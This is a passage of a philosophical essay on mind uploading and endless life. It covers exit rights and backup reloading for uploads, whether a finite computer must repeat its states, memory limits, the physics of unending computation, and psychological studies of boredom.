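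Even the four who left did not really escape, because the original ran them again hundreds of times, changing their surroundings in the hope that one would decide to stay. If he ran each of them 300 times for a quarter of an hour, they would have gone through 300 hours of panic in total, with no memory carried from one run to the next. When the new upload picks up a kitchen knife, he realises that the original would probably let him die and then start again without the knife.

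Durham's case suggests that a real exit must meet at least five conditions:

1. The upload knows about it.
2. The upload can reach it in any state of mind.
3. It is permanent.
4. It covers backups.
5. The operator cannot veto it.

Durham knew about his exit and where to find it, but that was all. Each condition also makes it harder to protect someone who asks to die on a bad day but would have been glad, a month later, that the request had been refused.

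### Leaving on a bad day

An endless life contains many bad days. Suppose that an upload with an instant exit answers Fischer's question every week, and that each week there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that passing despair will make it say no. It will last 100,000 weeks on average, or about 1,900 years, which is under two calendar years if it runs at 1,000 times human speed. Now suppose that it has to confirm its answer a month later before it can exit, and that the despair has lifted by then in 99 cases out of 100. The average rises to about 190,000 years.

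A waiting period could make a great difference, but someone has to decide whether to count it in calendar time or in the time the upload experiences. For an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, 30 calendar days would last 82 years, which is a long time to make a person who has asked to die wait. A wait of 30 experienced days would be over in 43 minutes of calendar time, before any human doctor could have a proper conversation with the upload. The operator could solve this by slowing the upload to human speed for the month.

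Waiting may do more than give a mood time to pass. Egan's Durham is in a hurry because the earlier uploads who waited longest seemed to find the decision hardest. After his parachute fails, he takes a long shower, eats breakfast, walks out into the sunshine and feels a bodily desire to go on existing. Soon he no longer knows whether he wants to leave. The delay may have saved him from a mistake, or a few comforts may have worn down his accurate judgement that he was in a prison. We can't tell which happened just because someone has stopped asking to leave, so an upload that asks should get not only time but at least the chance to talk in private to someone the operator doesn't employ.

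Pausing would stop the upload's distress at once, and people outside could take as long as they liked to look for the cause. But despair cannot ease during a pause, so the upload would wake in the same despair unless someone had changed its mind or its world.

Another safeguard is a trial of a changed life. The upload could move to a different simulation, slow down enough to see living friends, or accept treatment for depression. It would need to be able to refuse, and the trial would need a limit measured in the time the upload experiences. Otherwise, an operator could keep proposing another trial. The original Durham's reruns were trials of this sort, but without consent or a limit.

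Treatment also raises the problem of editing again, because an edit that only deletes the wish to leave will always appear to have worked. But we believe a patient who has recovered from depression and says she is glad to be alive, and a treated upload deserves the same trust if the treatment restored its interest in things. A record of exactly what the doctors changed would help others judge whether it did.

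The designers could also hide the exit so that no one uses it in a moment of despair, but then people in tedium couldn't use it either. Egan's arrangement, where everyone knows about the exit but has to go through several menus to reach it, is a reasonable compromise as long as the designers don't keep adding menus to discourage people from leaving, much as subscription companies discourage people from cancelling.

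Requiring sound judgement would be worse. In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher J. David Velleman thinks that circumstances bad enough to justify helping someone to die are also likely to impair her ability to decide rationally. If that also holds for uploads, a rule that let only those of sound mind end their lives would exclude many of those who most needed to. It would be better to let an upload make a request in any state of mind, but delay carrying it out. An upload could also leave instructions in advance, for instance to be stopped if it had been unable to communicate for 50 lived years.

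Someone whom tedium has left caring about nothing may not care enough to leave. Elina only had to not take the elixir again, but an upload in her state would have to act, such as by finding a menu and confirming its choice. Designers could imitate the elixir by asking each upload once a century whether it wanted to go on, and pausing it if it didn't answer. A friend or independent doctor could then wake it and ask again, in case it had merely forgotten.

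### Backups and copies

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make one of the few concrete proposals about restoring people from backups. It appears in a short discussion of laws for digital people, who might include uploads, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on how to prepare for a period of very rapid technological change. They point out that many human rights would make no sense for a digital person, and that some new ones might be necessary. Since it is easy to bring a digital person back from a saved copy, they suggest that "we might consider some kind of right to *permanently* exit certain conditions", which would involve a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded.

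The phrase "certain conditions" makes the right broader than a right to die. An upload that hated its job or its simulated resort could leave it for good and live somewhere else. Being able to leave would often be a better safeguard against hasty death than any waiting period, because many people who want to escape something don't want to stop existing. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse list the option of being turned off among the rights digital people might have.

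The proposal is tentative and not worked out in detail. The hardest case is a backup that has never objected to being restarted. Suppose an upload saves its state at the age of 500 and asks to die at 10,000. It can forbid anyone to restart it as it is now, but the saved 500-year-old was enjoying life and made no such request. If the ban covered only copies that had objected, the operator could start the younger version after the older one died.

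Only the 10,000-year-old is around to have an opinion, and she has lived through the 9,500 years that followed and knows how they turned out. Nobody can ask the 500-year-old without running her, and whether to run her is the question in dispute. Letting the 10,000-year-old decide might seem unfair to the 500-year-old, who had plenty to live for and would probably be pleased if someone woke her. But a stored state feels nothing and isn't waiting for anything.

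Giving her an exit each time she is reloaded is not enough to prevent harm if someone else can order another run. She could learn that her older self had left and decide for herself whether to stay. But Durham's first four uploads all had a working exit and used it every time, and they were still put through hundreds of reruns.

A practical answer is for the upload to attach an instruction to every backup she makes, such as "restore me after an accident, but not after I have chosen to die". The instruction would then record the 500-year-old's own wishes. If she had left no instruction, the later self's wishes seem the best guide. If an operator has already restarted a saved state and it promptly asked to stop, nobody should restart it to check whether the answer has changed, because it will ask to stop again.

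Copies that are already running are easier to deal with. If an upload has split into ten and one is tired of life, the other nine are now separate people who may be enjoying themselves. The tired one can leave, but it has no right to end their lives too. Even if it hasn't fully left while the others live, its wish not to exist would hardly justify killing nine people who want to go on living. The original Durham was wrong for the same reason to decide that his copy should stay.

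Shared backups are an intermediate case. Suppose two copies that split at age 500 share one backup from age 400, and one of them leaves. Deleting the backup would deprive the other copy of its insurance against accidents, but keeping it means someone could restart the life that both once had. If the remaining copy saved a new backup of its own, nobody would need the old one.

### Getting past the operator

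A ban on reloading is only useful if the operator obeys it. The operator physically controls the machine, so an upload can't guarantee its own exit as Elina could by refusing to drink the elixir. The upload might encrypt its backups and destroy the key, but an operator who can read the running program can also secretly make an unencrypted copy.

The operator also can't easily prove that it has behaved well. It can show an inspector that it has erased a file, but not that no other copy exists. The upload will never find out whether the exit worked, because it won't exist if it did, and it won't remember leaving if someone restores it from an earlier backup. It would therefore have to trust others, such as independent inspectors and courts that could punish the operator, to look after its interests.

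Laws might also differ between countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that countries that protect digital beings could fall behind those that don't, and might lower their standards as a result. An operator that didn't want to offer exits could move its computers to a country that doesn't require them, and residents might not know. Durham doesn't know which city he is running in, because the contract went to the lowest bidder.

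MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that advanced AI might let people make binding promises that last indefinitely, enforced by an independent AI system. An operator could use this to offer an exit that it couldn't later withdraw. But an enthusiastic newcomer could also use it to promise never to leave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such promises could remain in force even if everyone who made them came to regret them. If the exit is to be reliable, an upload must not be able to sign it away, for much the same reason that courts won't enforce a contract to become a slave.

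Finally, an operator could leave the exit in place but make sure that nobody wants to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that AI developers will be tempted to create digital minds that say they prefer servitude. As minimum design standards, they propose that minds that can feel should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a wish to leave their circumstances.

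The ability to wish to leave does not guarantee that anyone will act on the wish, so it is weaker than an exit. But an exit is of little use without it. An upload whose operator has edited out the thought of leaving cannot escape its existence, even if the exit works perfectly.

### Can it be bad to have the choice?

Velleman's main argument is that a recognised right to die would harm some patients even if they always knew what was best for them and never chose to die by mistake.

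He draws on Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining and Gerald Dworkin's on the value of choice. A night cashier is better off if he can't open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. If he can open it, doing so at gunpoint may well be his wisest choice, but he would still have been better off without the ability. Options can also do harm without threats. Someone invited to dinner can no longer be absent simply by default, because staying home now means refusing the invitation.

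A patient who receives the option of euthanasia is in a similar position. She can go on living, but other people will now see this as her choice and can ask her to justify it. Velleman imagines a person who arrives at the office each morning feeling that she needs to explain why she hasn't killed herself. For someone seriously ill, the company of friends and family may be the main thing making life worthwhile. If she can't persuade them that she has good reason to be alive, they may stop treating her as a reasonable person, and she could lose their company as well.

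The people she has to persuade are often paying for her care or exhausted by it. Even if they say nothing, she can guess what they might be thinking. She may then rightly conclude that dying is her best option, even though she would have been better off if nobody had offered her the choice.

Velleman does not oppose all euthanasia. He thinks the law should at most allow doctors to offer it, and never require them to, because no general rule could pick out the patients whom the offer would harm. The dispute continues in Britain, where proposed legislation on assisted dying is due to come up again this autumn. Daily Philosophy's *Fools, Heretics and a Geriatric Home in Weston-super-Mare* (2026) reviews the philosopher Kathleen Stock's new book against it.

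Velleman's argument may be weaker for uploads. A patient without the option of euthanasia will still die, often within months, which limits the harm of withholding it. An upload without an exit may have to endure tedium for as long as the machine runs. On any view that weighs an option's harms against its benefits, as Velleman's does, this counts heavily in favour of having an exit.

His solution would also work badly for uploads. He would rather trust doctors' discretion than write rules, and sometimes thinks the best public policy on euthanasia is none at all. In a digital afterlife, this would leave the decision to the operator, who has the most to gain from deciding badly.

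Velleman adds that he would not consider such arguments if he believed people had a moral right to end their lives. He denies that they do, for reasons he gives elsewhere. Someone who thinks uploads have this right can therefore accept everything he says about social pressure and still insist on a way out. On that view, the pressure should be reduced by other means.

Some of the burden of having a way out comes from how people learn about it. If a doctor raises euthanasia with a patient, the patient may well wonder what the doctor thinks of her life. If every upload has the same exit option in the same menu from the first day, nobody has been singled out. Asking uploads once a century whether they want to continue is worse in this respect, because they have to keep deciding to stay alive. The designers would have to choose between helping the apathetic upload that will never open the menu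 and sparing the contented one that would prefer not to be asked. They could ask only those who had requested it before uploading or had shown no interest in anything for a long time.

Having a choice can also be a comfort. Brittany Maynard, an American with untreatable brain cancer who ended her life in Oregon in 2014, wrote that the choice had given her a sense of peace when she would otherwise have been afraid. Similarly, an upload might enjoy its thousandth year more if it knew it didn't have to face its millionth. Velleman could accept this, since he agrees that some patients are right to welcome the option. But he was considering patients who had little left to live for and relied on other people's care. Healthy uploads that paid their own way would have much less reason to feel they had to justify staying alive.

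### Who pays for staying

Many uploads might be unable to pay for the computers that run them. A grandmother who knew that her grandchildren were paying could easily feel that she ought to die. Velleman compares dying for the sake of one's family to an expensive gift. People often refuse such gifts as too much to ask, and he objects that a society with a right to die could never refuse this one.

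In Egan's novel, visiting uploads also takes up a lot of their relatives' time. Uploads run seventeen times slower than people outside, and a visitor has to slow down to match. An afternoon's visit therefore takes half a week, so most relatives send video recordings instead.

The operator might also want residents to go. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, argue that if our world were a simulation, its owners would have limited computing power and would switch it off once it had served its purpose. They expect most kinds of simulation to be at risk within a few hundred years, except those that exist to resurrect the dead. A digital afterlife would be of this kind, and its purpose would last as long as its residents did. But its owners would still have to pay for it, and might lose interest.

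If the law forbade operators to switch residents off, they could save money by getting residents to switch themselves off. They could let the simulation decay, for example, or run unpopular residents so slowly that their friends gave up on them. Each departure would still look voluntary. An operator that charged by the year would have the opposite motive, and might hide the option to leave.

One remedy is to pay in advance. If an upload costs \$10,000 a year to run and a fund earns 2 per cent a year after inflation, then

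$$\frac{\$10{,}000}{0.02} = \$500{,}000$$

would pay for it indefinitely, as long as neither figure changed. To run at 1,000 times human speed might cost 1,000 times as much, or \$500 million, so most people would have to live slowly. The fund should belong to neither the operator nor the family, and neither should inherit what is left if the upload leaves. Otherwise, the people around it would still benefit from its death.

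An upload that ran out of money could also ask for a pause, since storing a mind should be much cheaper than running one. When Durham considers staying, he thinks of having himself suspended until computers are fast enough for people to visit him without slowing down. A pause is far better than dying for lack of money, and it leaves the decision about death for later. But a paused upload cannot ask anyone to restart it, so it would need somebody outside with both a duty to wake it and the money to do so.

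## Whether a finite machine can keep having new experiences

An upload that runs forever on a machine with limited memory must eventually return to a state it has been in before, because the machine has only finitely many states. That return would take extremely long to happen and would not bore anyone, though it seems to challenge the view that worthwhile things do not run out.

### Why a closed program must loop

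Take a program that contains both an upload and its simulated world. Its *total state* is everything in its memory at one moment, including the upload's thoughts, the simulated weather and any clock the program uses. Suppose that the program is deterministic, which means that each total state fixes the next one, and that nothing reaches it from outside. Then:

1. A memory of $n$ bits can be in $2^n$ different states, because each bit is either 0 or 1.
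2. After $2^n$ steps, the program has been through $2^n + 1$ states, counting the one it started in.
3. That is one more than the number of different states, so at least one state has occurred twice.
4. Whatever followed that state the first time must follow it again.
5. So the program goes through everything between the two occurrences again, in the same order, forever.

With 10 bits there are 1,024 states, so the first repeat comes by step 1,024 at the latest. If the state at step 300 is the same as the state at step 100, the program repeats the same 200 steps forever and never returns to the first hundred. With a randomly chosen rule for getting from each state to the next, the first repeat would come after about 40 steps on average.

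A human brain might hold something like $10^{15}$ bits. A memory of that size has

$$2^{10^{15}} \approx 10^{300{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

possible states, a number with about 300 trillion digits. It hardly matters whether the program takes a thousand steps a second or a quadrillion, since that changes the number of years by only 12 digits. Better hardware would raise the limit without removing it. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) puts the most that physics would allow a brain-sized surface to hold at about $8 \times 10^{67}$ bits, which is still finite.

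Outside input breaks step 4. If the upload gets letters from living relatives, or the program takes random numbers from a radioactive source, the same total state can lead to something different the second time. A coin has only two faces, but a series of tosses need never settle into a cycle. (The "random" numbers that most software uses would not help, because the program calculates them from a stored number that is part of the total state.)

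But the upload's own mind has a limited number of states. If what it experiences depends only on the state of its mind, it will eventually stop having new momentary experiences. The same goes for longer stretches. A mind of fixed size can experience a century in only a finite number of ways, so in an endless life at least one century would recur exactly, though nobody could predict when.

### The price of never repeating

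The same reasoning shows how little memory it takes to avoid a repeat. A program that runs through $t$ states without repeating one needs at least $t$ different states, so it needs

$$n \ge \log_2 t \text{ bits.}$$

This is also enough, because the program could keep a counter that goes up by one at each step. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 states, 11 for 2,048 and 20 for about a million. Doubling the time before the program loops takes one more bit. An operator could put off the loop forever by adding a little memory at longer and longer intervals.

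A program that takes a quadrillion steps a second for $10^{100}$ years takes about $3 \times 10^{122}$ steps in total. A counter of 407 bits could number them all, and that is about as much memory as a sentence of fifty letters takes up. So a closed program with a brain-sized memory would not have to repeat itself within $10^{100}$ years. It might still loop early if its designers were careless, or if they meant it to, like the skyscraper that Egan's Peer climbs down.

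A counter that keeps going up would prevent a program's total state from ever recurring, but it wouldn't make an upload's life more interesting. The upload could still spend eternity in an empty room. For each moment to be new to the upload itself, the extra bits would have to be in its mind, and even then it might not care that the day count had gone up.

Remembering the past takes much more memory than not repeating it. If a mind keeps a fixed number of bits from every second it lives, then living twice as long takes twice as much memory. A few hundred bits would be enough to give an upload a different future at every moment, but it would need an ever larger machine to keep its past as well.

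### Looping without boredom

When a total state recurs, all the upload's memories are exactly as they were the first time. It has no memory of having gone through the loop before, because that memory would make its state different. For the same reason, it cannot gradually grow bored with the loop. An upload that was delighted by a particular sunset on the first pass will be equally delighted on the millionth.

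Past experiences can make later ones tedious only if they leave some trace. A woman who has lost interest in opera either remembers the operas she has heard or responds less strongly because of them, and both are facts about her present state. Experiences also need only be similar, not identical, to become tedious. Elina's evenings on stage were alike in the ways that mattered to her, and after three centuries they bored her. So an upload could become permanently bored trillions of years before its program repeated a single state.

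Looping doesn't prevent tedium either. Suppose an upload has 10,000 happy years, gets bored, and later returns to an earlier state. If that state came after the boredom began, the happy years never return and the upload repeats bored ones forever. If it came before, the upload repeats both the happy years and the bored ones forever. The repetition argument shows that a closed program loops, but whether the loop is good depends on the experiences in it.

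### When a memory would be full

An upload would run out of room for new memories long before it had to repeat itself. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes how the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how fast people store information. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took tests, often multiple-choice, that could detect even a vague memory. In many of the experiments, people who had never seen the material took the same test, which showed how much people could guess. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent learning it, and got very nearly two bits a second for every kind of material.

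Over a lifetime this comes to somewhat more than $10^9$ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. A memory of $10^{15}$ bits would then last for

$$\frac{10^{15}\text{ bits}}{2 \text{ bits/s} \times 3.16 \times 10^7 \text{ s/year}} \approx 16 \text{ million lived years,}$$

or about 16,000 calendar years at 1,000 times human speed. Elina, at 342, would have stored about $2 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or one part in 46,000 of what she had room for. If her boredom is at all realistic, people don't have to fill their memories to get bored.

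Both numbers in this calculation are very uncertain. Merkle thinks that Landauer's estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. The estimate also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. The tests covered days at most, and people may later forget much of what they could still recognise by the end. But *experiencing* something involves far more information than remembering it. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025), a speculative preprint, allows 200,000 bits for each distinguishable moment of experience and 15 moments a second. An upload that kept a complete record at that rate would store 3 million bits a second.

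The brain's memory capacity is just as uncertain. Merkle quotes estimates of $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, and nobody is sure how many bits each one holds or whether all of them store memories. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports a study that put the total at around a quadrillion bytes, or $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) mentions other places where the brain might keep information, including the branches of neurons and even DNA, and these could hold far more.

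| Bits stored per second | Capacity in bits | Lived years until full |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{13}$ | 160,000 |
| 2 | $10^{15}$ | 16 million |
| 2 | $8 \times 10^{15}$ | 130 million |
| 3 million | $10^{15}$ | 11 |

Recall might also get worse well before memory was full. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Landauer speculates that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than it needs to store them. By the figures above, an ordinary adult has about a million bits of capacity for every bit remembered. Nobody knows how far that ratio could fall before recall suffered. If people needed a thousand bits of capacity for every bit remembered, the 16 million years would shrink to 16,000.

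An operator could add memory, but the upload would also have to find things in it. *Graceful forgetting* gives three arguments against keeping everything: storage is limited, old memories are less often useful, and searching takes effort. For example, an upload trying to recall a friend's name might have to search through all the names it had learned over a hundred million years.

People forget all the time, so their memory doesn't suddenly stop working like a full disk. An upload with a human memory would presumably end up forgetting about as much each year as it learned. It could then enjoy some old things afresh, though forgetting has drawbacks as a remedy for boredom. From then on, getting older would no longer increase the number of things it was tired of. So if tedium comes from remembering too much, the dangerous period is while memory is still growing. An upload that got through that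 period in good spirits might have less to fear from the next 16 million years than it had from the first 16 million.

### Whether physics allows an unending computation

All of this assumes that the machine can keep running. In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson was the first to work out in detail whether life could last forever in an expanding universe. He assumed that consciousness depends on a mind's structure rather than its material, which anyone who believes in uploading must also assume.

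A living thing uses energy and has to get rid of the heat. Dyson argued that one running at half the temperature would think half as fast but use only a quarter of the power, so each thought would use half as much energy. As the universe cooled, a society could therefore do more and more thinking with each unit of energy it had left. But a colder body is worse at radiating heat. At half the temperature, it can get rid of only an eighth as much, so below a certain temperature it would produce heat faster than it could lose it.

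Dyson's solution was hibernation. Life could switch itself off for longer and longer periods while its radiators went on working. Suppose that both the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake fall in proportion to $t^{-p}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. Then

$$\text{lived time} \propto \int t^{-2p}\,dt, \qquad \text{energy used} \propto \int t^{-3p}\,dt.$$

If $p$ is more than 1/3 but no more than 1/2, lived time grows without limit while the total energy used stays finite. Dyson chose 3/8, which makes lived time grow as the fourth root of calendar time, so the universe has to get 16 times older for a society's lived time to double. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the sun gives off in a few hours.

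Dyson also saw the memory problem, and thought it hardly worth being immortal if one had to "erase all trace of one's origins" to make room for new experiences. A digital memory made from a finite number of atoms can't grow forever. He proposed an analogue memory instead, such as the angle between two stars, which could hold more digits as the universe expanded. Its capacity would grow as the logarithm of time, which is just fast enough to avoid repeating a state but much too slow to keep a fixed amount of information from every year.

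Twenty years later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a *cosmological constant*, an energy of empty space that does not thin out as space expands. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that Dyson's scheme fails in such a universe. Space would always contain faint radiation at a fixed temperature, and nothing could stay colder than that without using energy for refrigeration. The energy needed for each thought therefore could not fall below a certain minimum. The acceleration also carries most of the universe out of reach, so a civilisation would have a limited supply of energy and could think only a finite number of thoughts.

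New information from outside the machine would also dwindle. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in a little over two trillion years, the expansion of the universe will have stretched the light from everything beyond our local group of galaxy clusters until nobody can detect it. An upload that relied on astronomy for new experiences would then need another source.

They also give reasons to doubt Dyson's scheme in any expanding universe. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, and every clock made of finitely many particles eventually breaks. Nobody would be awake to repair it, so the society would sleep forever.

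A computer can in principle avoid spending energy on a calculation if it works slowly enough and never erases anything. But a mind with limited memory has to erase old information to take in anything new. Krauss and Starkman say that without erasing, it could manage only an "eternal reshuffling of the same data", which they would not call life. So the only kind of computation that might go on forever without using up energy is a loop, and the repetition argument is about that kind of life.

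In NASA's *Life in the Universe*, Dyson describes a "friendly battle" in which neither side had conceded after six months. He thought they disagreed because he took life to be analogue and his opponents took it to be digital. He also thought analogue life could survive conditions that would kill digital life. This would be little help to an upload on an ordinary digital computer.

In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney offer a different defense of Dyson's strategy. They agree that a cosmological constant would be fatal to it, but note that something else might be causing the acceleration. If the energy of that other source thins out fast enough as the universe expands, the background radiation keeps cooling and Dyson's strategy can work. Krauss and Starkman claim that a finite system must eventually settle into its lowest energy state and stop. Freese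 and Kinney reply that in this kind of universe, lower states would keep becoming available. They admit that this reply is speculative, and that a system with an endless supply of new states may not count as finite.

Even so, Freese and Kinney think that any individual is "doomed to mortality", because no individual could collect enough matter to store more than a finite number of memories. This is an odd use of "mortality", because people disagree about whether an upload that had forgotten its first million years would have died. Those who accept Chappell's rope of overlapping projects would say that it had not.

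A finite supply of energy could still last a very long time. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a civilisation could do more computing with the same supply if it waited for the universe to cool. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), one sensible time to start would be in about 270 billion years, when the background temperature has fallen to $10^{-8}$ degrees above absolute zero. A human brain runs at 310 degrees above absolute zero and uses about 20 watts, or one joule every twentieth of a second. If an upload needed no more energy than a brain at 310 degrees, and its energy needs fell in proportion to the temperature, then one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would give it about 49 years of experience.

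### Very long against endless

If the universe has a cosmological constant, nobody will live forever, in a computer or anywhere else. Krauss and Starkman put the physical limits at more than $10^{50}$ to $10^{100}$ years. Someone might hope that this makes Williams's argument irrelevant, since no life would be endless.

Williams's argument applies even if the machine will eventually stop, because it requires only a life long enough for a person to run out of reasons to live it. He thought 342 years had been enough for Elina. On Gorman's version of the argument, someone might run out of projects at the age of 100,000, and it would make no difference to her whether the machine would run for another billion years or forever.

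Some other arguments about immortality do depend on life being infinite. Perrett's complaint about reaching the same goal infinitely often does not apply to someone who lives for a million years and reaches it twice. Similarly, a marriage's share of a finite life is never zero, though in a life of $10^{50}$ years it would be almost zero.

An endless life also makes permanent tedium certain if the risk of it stays constant, but not if the risk shrinks fast enough. Suppose an upload has a one-in-a-million chance each year of falling into permanent tedium. Its chance of avoiding this is 37 per cent over a million years, about one in nine million over 16 million years, and zero over an endless life. With a constant risk, then, a very long life is almost as bad as an endless one. But if the risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total could never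 exceed 2 per cent, even in an endless life. For endlessness to support his view, Williams would have to show that the risk does not shrink fast enough, and he cannot infer that from the length of the life.

The physical limit would prevent an upload from getting bored only if its interests lasted until the machine stopped. To fill $10^{100}$ years with consecutive 50-year projects, it would need $2 \times 10^{98}$ of them, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Few of Williams's critics need to claim that an upload could find that many. Someone who would be content with a million good years needs 20,000 such projects, or a few hundred pleasures that she can keep enjoying in rotation.

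## How bad inescapable tedium would be

If an upload lost interest in everything at the age of 100,000 and its machine was going to run for another billion years, it would have nearly its whole life still to live. If it could not leave, it would matter a great deal what those years felt like. Elina Makropulos is cold and indifferent but does not seem to be in agony, and it isn't obvious whether an eternity in her condition would be closer to torture or to a dreamless sleep.

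### Painful tedium and numb tedium

Psychologists usually define boredom as unpleasant. In *The Unengaged Mind*, Eastwood and colleagues (2012) drew on several theories of boredom and concluded that all of them describe an "aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". They argue that this happens because a bored person cannot focus her attention on anything around her or on her own thoughts.

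On this definition, a bored person wants to be engaged, so someone without that wish isn't bored, however empty her days are. Tedium could therefore be painful, if the person still longs to be absorbed but nothing absorbs her, or numb, if the longing has gone too.

Williams's argument doesn't necessarily lead to the numb form of boredom, because he thinks an immortal runs out only of categorical desires, the ones that give a person a reason to go on living. The wish for something interesting to do is conditional on being alive, and it could outlast all the others. An upload might then have nothing to live for and still hate being bored.

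The Roman philosopher Seneca seems to have had both forms in mind. *Same Same but Different What is Boredom Actually* quotes a passage in which he complains that day and night and the seasons only go round in a circle, which sometimes makes him feel seasick. He then mentions people who judge life to be "not painful but empty". The paper infers that boredom might be worse than pain for a Stoic. That fits the seasickness, but the people he mentions seem to find life pointless rather than unbearable.

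Numb tedium, in which a person loses interest without minding, does occur. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described a man who had suffered damage deep in his brain after a wasp sting. He could spend whole days doing nothing without being bored, though his loss of interest came from the injury rather than a long life.

If a life goes well or badly only because of how it feels, an eternity of complete numbness is neither good nor bad. If missing out on good things is also bad, numb tedium is a loss, but so is death, and it is hard to see why a numb upload would be worse off than a dead one. It might still be a pity that nobody could let the upload die. The case for treating inescapable tedium as a catastrophe therefore depends on the tedium being painful.

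### A signal with nothing to signal

Boredom may hurt because it signals that it is time to move on to something else. In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) think mental effort feels bad because of how the mind represents the costs and benefits of a task, not because effort uses up some physical resource. *Inattention over time-on-task* (2025) explains how this applies to boredom. People can do only a few things at once, so they have to keep comparing what they are doing with what they could be doing instead. The longer they stick at one task, the less they generally gain from it and the more they would gain from a change.

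Suppose an hour of proofreading is worth five units to a woman in the morning and two by the evening, and an hour's walk is worth four at either time. In the morning she would lose one unit an hour by walking instead of proofreading. By the evening she loses two units an hour by staying at her desk, and her boredom is a sign of that loss.

On this theory, boredom has nothing to signal if nothing engages an upload, because every alternative is as worthless as what it is doing now. The feeling might then fade, leaving the numb form of tedium. But it might equally well continue without serving any purpose, like the pain some people feel in a limb they have lost. Our ancestors nearly always had something better to do, so there was little selection pressure for boredom to fade when no better option existed.

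We can't tell from the theory which would happen. But it suggests that the upload would lose very little by having the pain removed, provided there really was nothing better for it to do.

### Fifteen minutes alone

The best-known evidence of how much people dislike having nothing to do is *Challenges of the disengaged mind* (Wilson and colleagues, 2014). The researchers asked people to sit in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without their phones or anything to write with, and entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the first six studies, about half of the 146 students rated their enjoyment at or below the midpoint of the scale. When other participants tried it at home, 32 per cent admitted to cheating, for instance by listening to music. In a comparison with 15 people in each group, those who could read or browse the web rated their enjoyment at 6.9 out of 9, against 3.2 for those who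 could only think.

In the tenth study, participants first tried an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that would shock them. Among those who had said they would pay, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed it at least once. One man pressed it 190 times, and the researchers left him out of their averages.

The researchers concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that it drove them to hurt themselves. Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, point out that 57 per cent never pressed the shock button and only 17 per cent pressed it more than twice. A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent nearly all the time just thinking. In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) say they had expected people to enjoy thinking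 and the results surprised them.

A later set of four experiments with 254 people casts more doubt on the original explanation. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful, then increased it by 30 per cent. In the first experiment, 70 people could choose between four buttons, which gave a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. Of the 70, 62 shocked themselves, most of them tried all four buttons, and half gave themselves ten shocks or more, although someone who only wanted a distraction could have used the weakest. On average, they rated the 15 minutes as slightly pleasant and only moderately boring. People also shocked themselves when the researchers had helped them to think of something nice.

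Eder and colleagues think many participants were simply curious, though boredom may have contributed, since people who found the wait more boring tended to press more often. Curiosity is a much less alarming motive than desperation, and it would not last, because an upload that had felt every kind of shock would have nothing left to find out.

None of these experiments comes close to inescapable tedium. The participants knew that they would soon be free, and 15 minutes is one 35-millionth of a thousand years. The results do show that people tend not to enjoy being left in an empty room, even with a lifetime of memories to think about. Wilson's participants didn't enjoy themselves any more when they planned their thoughts in advance. So an operator could not assume that an upload with nothing to do would be happy alone with its thoughts.

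### Weeks, years and decades

Surveys of daily life cover longer periods. Alycia Chin and colleagues (2017) collected 1.1 million reports from 3,867 American adults, who received phone prompts every half hour for about ten days to record what they were doing and how they felt. Nearly two thirds reported boredom at least once, but it appeared in fewer than 3 per cent of reports. People were bored more often while studying, working, or in other situations where they had little choice about what to do.

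In the survey, young people were bored more often than older ones. This counts against the view that boredom builds up as people use up what life has to offer, although Williams's defenders can answer that 80 years is too short for that to happen. Part of the difference came from how the two groups spent their time, so an upload that chose its own activities might be bored less often than one whose operator ran its day. The survey compared people of different ages at one time rather than following anyone through life, and it cannot show what happens after 1,000 years.

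More entertainment doesn't seem to guarantee less boredom. In surveys cited in the paper, boredom increased among young people between 2008 and 2020, even though they had more and more to watch. *Fast forward to boredom* examines whether switching between videos makes people more bored. If it does, a simulated resort with a million attractions could have the same effect. But surveys of how young people's lives changed over 12 years don't show how an individual would respond to endless choice.

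Solitary confinement is a closer comparison, because the prisoner can't leave. In a study published in 2003, the psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 men in an isolation unit at Pelican Bay, a prison in California. About nine in ten reported anxiety, and nearly three quarters reported that their emotions had gone flat. A person can apparently be distressed and numb at once, so numbness might not spare a bored upload the pain. Haney had no comparison group of other prisoners, though, and many people who end up in isolation were already unwell. A year-long study in Colorado, published in 2010, tested isolated prisoners repeatedly and found that most did not get worse, which surprised the researchers. Critics have disputed the reliability of its data.

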